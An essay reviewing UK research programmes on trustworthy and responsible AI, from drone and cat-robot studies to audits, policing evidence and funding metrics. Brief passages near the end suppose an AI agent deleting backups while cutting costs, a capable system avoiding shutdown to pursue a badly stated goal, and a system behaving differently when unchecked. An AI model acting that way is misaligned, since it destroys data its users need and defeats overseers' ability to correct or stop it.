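A larger Southampton-led study, published in 2025, examined how people use a machine's advice. In *A User Study Evaluation of Predictive Formal Modelling at Runtime*, Abioye, Hunt and colleagues asked 180 people to deliver 40 parcels within six minutes by adding or removing simulated drones, each of which cost money to run. Some rounds came with a forecast of the finishing time. A program simulated the rest of the mission many times from the drones' current positions and battery levels, then displayed the time by which 99% of the simulations had succeeded. In other rounds the display looked the same, but the program picked a random time between 200 and 400 seconds ahead. Participants were split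 into three groups of 60, and each group tried two of the three conditions.

| Comparison | Finished on time |
|---|---|
| Real forecast against none | 46 against 29 |
| Random forecast against none | 46 against 25 |
| Random forecast against real | 49 against 46 |

Deliveries were about as punctual with the random forecast as with the real one, so a company that judged the two displays by punctuality alone would have no reason to prefer the real one. The random forecast never fell below 200 seconds, so near the end it indicated failure even when success was certain, which probably frightened people into adding drones. They spent about £55 a parcel, compared with £54 with the real forecast.

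This is the most useful of the programme's drone results, although it provides no direct evidence about trust. The team asked participants about trust but discarded the answers because they failed a standard test of consistency. The participants were volunteers playing a short game, and only 3% had first-hand experience with drones. Professionals who used the same display every day might soon notice that it was nonsense, as some of the volunteers did.

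The hub's grant also supported *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, a small study by Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026). They showed 34 people seven-second clips of drones in four colours and asked which colour had lost a drone. A group that had just shrunk slightly tended to feel like harder work than one that had been that size all along. The effect disappeared after large changes, perhaps because a big jump makes people start afresh. The differences were modest, and software could do the job of watching for a missing drone.

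### Cat Royale

The hub also paid artists to provoke people into thinking about trust. For Cat Royale, Nottingham researchers and the Brighton artists' group Blast Theory built a brightly coloured enclosure where a robot arm played with three cats for six hours a day over twelve days. *Designing Multispecies Worlds for Robots, Cats, and Humans* (Schneiders, Mancini and colleagues, 2024) describes how the system chose games. A camera system recognised each cat, and every few minutes a program proposed a game for one of them, such as dragging a feather on a string. The artists scored how keenly the cats had played, from 0 to 5, and the program used the scores to learn what each cat liked.

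The robot offered more than 500 activities, and no cat had to leave because of stress or injury. But it was much less autonomous than it looked on film. The artists rejected 226 of the program's proposals, roughly three in ten, and the arm moved only while an operator held down a button. On the third day the operator had to stop the arm and untangle a feather boa from some pipes. On the tenth, a cat called Clover pulled so hard on a toy bird that a joint gave way and the operator briefly lost control.

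Some of the rejections illustrate the specification problem. The program was designed to raise a score that measured enthusiastic play but left out weight. Cats are enthusiastic about treats, and the artists had to turn down a meaty stick for Clover because she had eaten enough.

Cat Royale is weak evidence about whether people or cats trust robots. Schneiders and colleagues did not formally evaluate it and left audience reactions to later work, and the artists who scored the cats' enjoyment wanted the show to succeed. It is better evidence of how many people a supposedly autonomous robot may need. The team included two robot operators, a welfare officer and someone to look after the toys, and few households could provide such a team.

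### Defence

The question of oversight is most serious for weapons. The hub commissioned a review of defence policy by Juljan Krause, a doctoral researcher at Southampton. The review considers how to improve the armed forces' trust in autonomous systems and how private innovation complicates this, according to the University of Southampton's *Trustworthy Autonomous Systems (TAS) Hub*.

Ramchurn and Muffy Calder, a computer scientist at the University of Glasgow, gave evidence to the House of Lords committee on AI in weapon systems. The committee's December 2023 report, *Proceed with Caution*, recommended that the government adopt a working definition of autonomous weapons, keep them under human control at every stage of their life, and seek an international ban on AI in nuclear command. Human control was already a standard demand in this debate, so its inclusion does not show that the two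 witnesses changed the committee's mind.

The hub was close to the defence industry. Its partners included BAE Systems, Thales and QinetiQ, and the programme for its *TAS Showcase 2024* (2024) lists a talk on using drones to "trailblaze the future of warfare". The panel that followed had speakers from the defence ministry's research laboratory, Thales, BAE Systems and Cranfield University, but none from groups that campaign against autonomous weapons. Researchers need to talk to the people who build these systems, but a programme about socially beneficial machines should also have included people who think some of these machines should not exist.

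### After language models

The programme celebrated its work at a showcase in London in March 2024, though Ramchurn still referred to "early results" in the welcome. RAI UK was already running by then. The Herald had reported its funding during London Tech Week in 2023, with Ramchurn again in charge. The hub's main legacy to RAI UK was probably Ramchurn's continued leadership and a network of researchers who had learned to work across disciplines, rather than a tested method for making machines trustworthy.

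ChatGPT had been out for 15 months by the time of the showcase. An obvious criticism is that the programme focused on the wrong machines. UKRI had designed it around robots, vehicles and drones, while public concern was moving to general-purpose models that write, program and give advice. None of the descriptions of the showcase's 26 stands mentions a large language model. The security node worked with them near the end of the programme, but mainly as a tool for building social values into navigation and transport decisions.

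UKRI could not reasonably have predicted ChatGPT in 2020, but many of the programme's questions apply to AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to carry out tasks. Suppose a company tells an agent to cut its computing bill and the agent deletes the backups. The company never said to keep them because that seemed obvious, much as nobody tells a warehouse robot that walls stay still. The experiment with random forecasts is relevant too, because people who supervise agents also rely on progress reports that they may not be able to check.

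The methods carry over less well to general-purpose agents. Abeywickrama and colleagues note that most driverless cars rely on a carefully limited domain, such as certain roads in certain weather, which makes it feasible to specify what they should do. A general-purpose agent may draft a contract and then reorganise a database, so its makers cannot list the situations it will meet. A supervisor also cannot watch it as the operator watched the arm in Cat Royale, which made one movement at a time, in plain view, and stopped when the operator released a button. An agent can take hundreds of steps before anyone reads the first, and stopping it cannot undo some of them, such as deleting a backup.

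## Responsible AI UK, from 2023

RAI UK began on 1 May 2023, five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, so its work included language models from the start. It does some research itself, but it mainly selects and funds research by others.

### Money and calls

In *Responsible and trustworthy artificial intelligence*, UKRI offered £25 million, with the possibility of £5 million more, for a single team to lead UK research on the subject. It suggested dividing the initial money about equally among the team, research the team commissioned, and competitions open to others. Southampton won with partners including King's College London, Nottingham, Cambridge and Glasgow. The award was £31 million, according to the University of Southampton's *UK plans to become AI powerhouse with £31million investment* (2023), and UKRI later added £4 million.

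UKRI's *£12 million for UK projects to address rapid AI advances* gives the programme's length as four years, while King's College London's *Responsible AI UK* gives it as five. Five is closer, because the original call set the grant to end on 31 March 2028, a month short of five years. The four-year figure probably comes from the largest research projects, which started a year later.

RAI UK held four town halls, in London, Belfast, Glasgow and Cardiff, and 22 smaller roundtables to find out what researchers and others wanted. Its first annual report, *Vision to Reality*, gives the three themes that emerged: how organisations and economies can use AI responsibly, how to reduce AI's harms while keeping its benefits, and how to govern it across borders. These themes seem broad enough to include almost any project on responsible AI. RAI UK opened its first two funding calls in July 2023, when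 only the London town hall had taken place, so the themes mainly shaped the call for the largest projects that November.

The calls drew more than 370 applications in the first year. RAI UK funded 23 projects, or about one in 16.

| Type of project | Number | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Keystone | 3 | Large research projects lasting up to four years |
| International partnership | 11 | Work with research centres abroad |
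| Impact accelerator | 7 | Putting existing research to use |
| Satellite | 2 | Studies of productivity and of public opinion |

Southampton leads three of the 23 projects, judging by the first name on each project's team list. One is about the safety of AI in aircraft, ships and communications. Another has produced a guide to responsible AI for online learning in sub-Saharan Africa. The third, with Northeastern University in the United States, checks mental health language tools for bias. Three is a good share given that researchers from 28 universities are involved, but all three are international partnerships. Other universities lead the keystone projects, which received £10.5 million between them.

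UKRI's *Responsible AI UK keystone projects* barred RAI UK's own investigators from leading a keystone project or charging their time to one, but allowed them to be co-leads or advisers. Calder, who chairs RAI UK's skills work, is on the team of PROBabLE Futures, one of the winning projects. The rules allow this, but a stricter rule would have been easier to defend. The call offered funding for three to five projects, and RAI UK chose three, each at about the maximum of £3.5 million.

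### PHAWM: audits by people outside AI

Audits check whether an AI system harms people, and specialists have usually done them without involving the people affected. PHAWM (Participatory Harm Auditing Workbenches and Methodologies) is building software and procedures that would let people with no training in AI carry out these audits. Simone Stumpf leads the project from Glasgow, with 31 researchers at seven universities and 28 outside partners, including Microsoft and the Information Commissioner's Office.

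One of its test cases is SPARRA, a program that covers about 80% of people in Scotland and estimates each month how likely each of them is to need emergency hospital admission within a year. Suppose 100 people in one district will need admission and the program flags 72 of them. If 20 of the 100 rarely see a doctor and so have thin medical records, the program might flag only 8 of those 20, but 64 of the other 80. A statistician could find this gap in minutes once someone thought of comparing the two groups, and a patient or a district nurse may be more likely to think of it.

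PHAWM began by asking such people what they would need. In three-hour workshops, 17 patients, teachers and parents discussed what information an auditor should have and how to measure a harm, and commented on mock-ups of the software. In six more workshops and two evaluation sessions, another 96 people who work in cultural heritage explained how they currently do their jobs and helped write realistic cases for an audit. For example, a library might use generative AI to describe old photographs, and the AI might invent a date or repeat a prejudice from the original caption.

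According to RAI UK's *Annual Report 2025* (2025), both groups preferred the word "event" to "harm" because it also covers good outcomes. This is understandable, but there is a risk that auditors will record a harm as an event without having to say that anybody is worse off.

The team released the first version of its software, with open code, in October 2025. The workshops helped to design it, but they could not show whether untrained auditors find faults that specialists miss. SPARRA would make a good test because specialists have already found bias in it, so the team could check whether patients and nurses find the same bias or something new. However, the detailed data are not public, and RAI UK acknowledges on its *PHAWM* page that this is an obstacle.

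The project is also studying AI-written health articles on Wikipedia in languages with few editors. Arabic has more speakers than almost any other language, but its Wikipedia has only a tenth as many articles as the English one, and fewer than 4,000 people maintain them. If editors fill the gap with AI text that contains mistakes, developers may train the next models on those mistakes. PHAWM's output in 2025 included two papers on auditing generative AI in cultural heritage and a study of how ChatGPT has affected engagement with Wikipedia.

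### PROBabLE Futures: from police to court

PROBabLE Futures, which Marion Oswald leads from Northumbria University, studies what happens to an uncertain result as it passes through the criminal justice system. Police use AI programs to recognise faces, predict offending and map networks of suspects. These programs produce probabilities, but the people who later receive the results may not know that or what the probabilities refer to.

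Suppose the police compare a picture of a burglar with a database of 100,000 faces. The program wrongly matches an innocent person once in every 10,000 comparisons, so it will produce about 10 false matches. Even if the burglar is in the database and the program finds him, he is one of about 11 people on the list. Without other evidence, each of them has about a 9% chance of being the burglar.

The analyst who runs the search writes "possible match, needs checking". A detective summarises this as "identified by facial recognition". At trial, a lawyer may tell the jury that the program is right 99.99% of the time. That figure is correct for a single comparison with an innocent person, but a juror could easily mistake it for the chance that the defendant is guilty.

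Further evidence can make the mistake worse, for example if a witness then picks the suspect out of a line-up. The program selected him because he looks like the burglar, and an honest witness may pick him for the same reason, so the identification can seem like independent confirmation when it isn't.

The project covers policing, prosecution, trial, sentencing and probation. It has collected studies of mock trials from several countries to see how uncertain AI results affect proceedings, and it plans to run its own mock trials with AI results as evidence. It has also mapped the use of such AI systems in England and Wales and written a checklist for police forces. The mock trials are probably the most valuable part, since they could show which wording leads jurors to understand the results correctly, and a police force could adopt that wording at almost no cost.

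### AdSoLve: language models in medicine and law

AdSoLve, led by Maria Liakata at Queen Mary University of London, tests large language models for use in medical diagnosis and monitoring, mental health support, and legal help. The team first works with doctors, lawyers and others to build a benchmark, a standard set of tests that a hospital or regulator could use on any model. It then tries to fix the weaknesses the tests reveal, such as errors in reasoning about time. For example, a model that summarises a patient's notes must not attribute a rash in June to a drug the patient stopped taking in March.

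According to RAI UK's 2025 annual report, pilots of AdSoLve's toolkit at three NHS trusts cut "identified demographic bias" in diagnostic tools by 15% and made clinicians 20% more confident in AI outputs. The report cites no study for either figure, and it does not give the number of clinicians or tools or explain how bias and confidence were measured. The figures should carry very little weight until those details are published.

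Even accurate figures would be hard to interpret. If a tool misses a disease in 20% of women and 10% of men, a 15% reduction would narrow the gap from 10 percentage points to 8.5. The gap could also shrink because the tool became worse at diagnosing men. The rise in confidence is even harder to interpret, because clinicians who became 20% more confident in a tool that was still biased might overrule it less often when it was wrong.

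AdSoLve has published a lot of work that others can check, including a review of how researchers evaluate language models for legal tasks and an audit of social bias in models that link pictures to text. This work is a much better reason to take the project seriously than the two percentages.

The three keystone projects all depend on knowing what people outside AI want from it. UKRI gave £750,000 to a smaller project, Public Voices in AI, to study this directly. Helen Kennedy and Ros Williams at Sheffield led a review of over 300 studies of public attitudes and a survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers. They also ran a fund of up to £195,000 for four projects with groups that surveys tend to miss, such as platform workers and asylum seekers. The main product is a framework and workbook for involving the public, which will be useful if developers are willing to change their plans in response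 to what the public tells them.

### Counting influence

By August 2025 the programme's researchers had recorded 157 publications, 432 engagement activities and 36 influences on policy. These totals measure activity, although RAI UK presents them as a measure of "significant real-world impact". Each paper adds one to the publication total, however widely it is read or used.

The totals also depend on what people log. RAI UK's online list of publications has three entries for the same paper on peer assessment, and credits AdSoLve with a study of materials that use light to drive chemical reactions. The official count may not include the repeats, but the list shows that a total is a poor measure of work on responsible AI. Further funding is also hard to count. The 2025 annual report records £1.9 million in one place and estimates "at least £3 million" in another.

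Influence on policy is the hardest to judge, because researchers may record a consultation response as an influence whether or not anyone acted on it. One example is RAI UK's evidence to Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, which opened an inquiry into human rights and the regulation of AI in July 2025. Eight researchers, including Ramchurn, sent a submission on behalf of RAI UK and a related project on citizen-centred AI, and PROBabLE Futures sent its own. Sarah Kiden, a Southampton researcher who studies how the public can understand and trust AI, gave oral evidence on 29 October.

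The invitation to speak shows that the committee thought Kiden worth hearing. RAI UK's *Reports* page lists the submission and the hearing but does not connect them to any recommendation. As with the Lords inquiry on weapons, a recommendation that matched the submission would be weak evidence of influence if other witnesses had asked for the same thing. A citation would be somewhat stronger evidence, although committees often cite witnesses to support views they already hold. The best evidence would be an unusual proposal that appeared first in the submission, then in the committee's recommendations, and finally in law.

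One of the smaller projects comes closer to this standard. Karen Yeung's team at Birmingham represented Europe's equality bodies on the committees that write technical standards for the EU's AI Act. The team reports securing provisions on fundamental rights in the drafts on risk management, data governance and other subjects. Anyone can check whether the provisions remain in the published standards. If they do, companies that sell high-risk AI in Europe will have a practical reason to follow them.

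### Which risks should come first

At the launch in June 2023, Ramchurn said that people did not need to fear AI and that "it won't threaten humanity". Two weeks earlier, Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of the field, had signed a public statement ranking the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Ramchurn's remark directly contradicted some of the most respected researchers in the field, and the press release contains no argument for it.

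There is a reasonable case, however, for RAI UK's focus on present harms. A man arrested because of a false face match suffers now, and researchers can study his case, measure how often such arrests happen and propose a remedy, which they cannot do with a machine that does not exist. In its call for keystone projects, RAI UK complained that the government had highlighted longer-term safety while "short to medium term risks remain outstanding". Work on present harms may also help later, because a country that can audit a hospital's software and hold its makers responsible is better prepared for more dangerous systems.

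Researchers who prioritise loss of control worry about AI that people can no longer correct or switch off. If a very capable system pursues a badly stated goal, it has a reason to avoid being switched off, since it could not achieve the goal afterwards. A hospital can repair a biased program after the first complaint, but there may be no second chance with a system like this, so the research has to be done before such a system is built. Audits may not be enough either, because they assume that a system behaves the same way when nobody is checking.

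This second argument holds even if loss of control is unlikely, as long as it is possible and very hard to reverse. Evidence about biased programs and false matches cannot rule that out, so Ramchurn's prediction was much too confident. RAI UK's choice of work is easier to defend as a division of labour. The government set up a separate AI Safety Institute later in 2023 to examine the most advanced models, and somebody also had to study the effects of AI in police stations and hospitals.

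The two kinds of research overlap more than the argument suggests. One AdSoLve paper examines whether a language model's written reasoning guides its answer or only justifies it afterwards. Doctors need to know this before relying on a model's explanation of a diagnosis. So do people who fear losing control of AI, because reading a model's reasoning is one of the main ways to notice that it is planning something its makers do not want.

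Ramchurn later became a senior adviser to the International AI Safety Report, which about 100 experts produced in January 2025 with Bengio as chair. The report covers the risks of advanced AI, including loss of control. Ramchurn advised mainly on sustainability, so the role doesn't show a change of position. In the 2025 annual report, Ramchurn wrote that RAI UK had revised its strategy to seek "greater present impacts while anticipating future threats and challenges". This gives more weight to future threats than the 2023 remark did, but it neither repeats nor withdraws the earlier prediction.

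### Recent work and the end of the grant

RAI UK has recently put more effort into bringing researchers together. In September 2025, it and two other UKRI-funded research hubs held the first UK AI Research Symposium, at Northumbria University. About 340 people from 59 institutions attended, and almost a third were postdoctoral researchers. They presented more than 50 papers. Although UKRI had already spent a lot on its AI researchers, this was the first time they had met as a single community.

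The International Ambassadors Council followed in October, chaired by Hall and Sana Khareghani, a former head of the government's Office for AI. Its first sessions included people from China, India, Australia and the United States. They wanted to find "distinct, apolitical niches" and to make different countries' rules work together without requiring the same rules everywhere. This aim is modest but sensible when the American and Chinese governments agree on so little. The members planned to meet in Delhi in February 2026 to decide what the council would do.

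In January 2026 RAI UK (2026) announced 11 collaboration grants worth close to £200,000 in total, about £18,000 each. A Warwick team is using one to evaluate software that writes notes from the audio of hospital consultations. Jadu Dash at Southampton is working with Ordnance Survey, the national mapping agency, on the ethical use of location data. Grants of this size can pay for workshops or a short study, but not for a trial large enough to show whether patients benefit.

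RAI UK also has a network of more than 60 "AI champions" in the NHS who promote responsible use of AI among their colleagues. It planned to begin a pilot with a regional health and care system in 2026. The pilot could provide the evidence that AdSoLve's percentages lack, if RAI UK publishes what it measured and compares the results with those from similar places that did not take part.

Under the original terms, RAI UK cannot spend the grant after 31 March 2028, and UKRI allows extensions only in exceptional circumstances. UKRI expected from the beginning that the team would find other support, but even the higher estimate of follow-on funding is less than a tenth of the £35 million. RAI UK would need another large public grant to keep funding research at other universities on close to the present scale.
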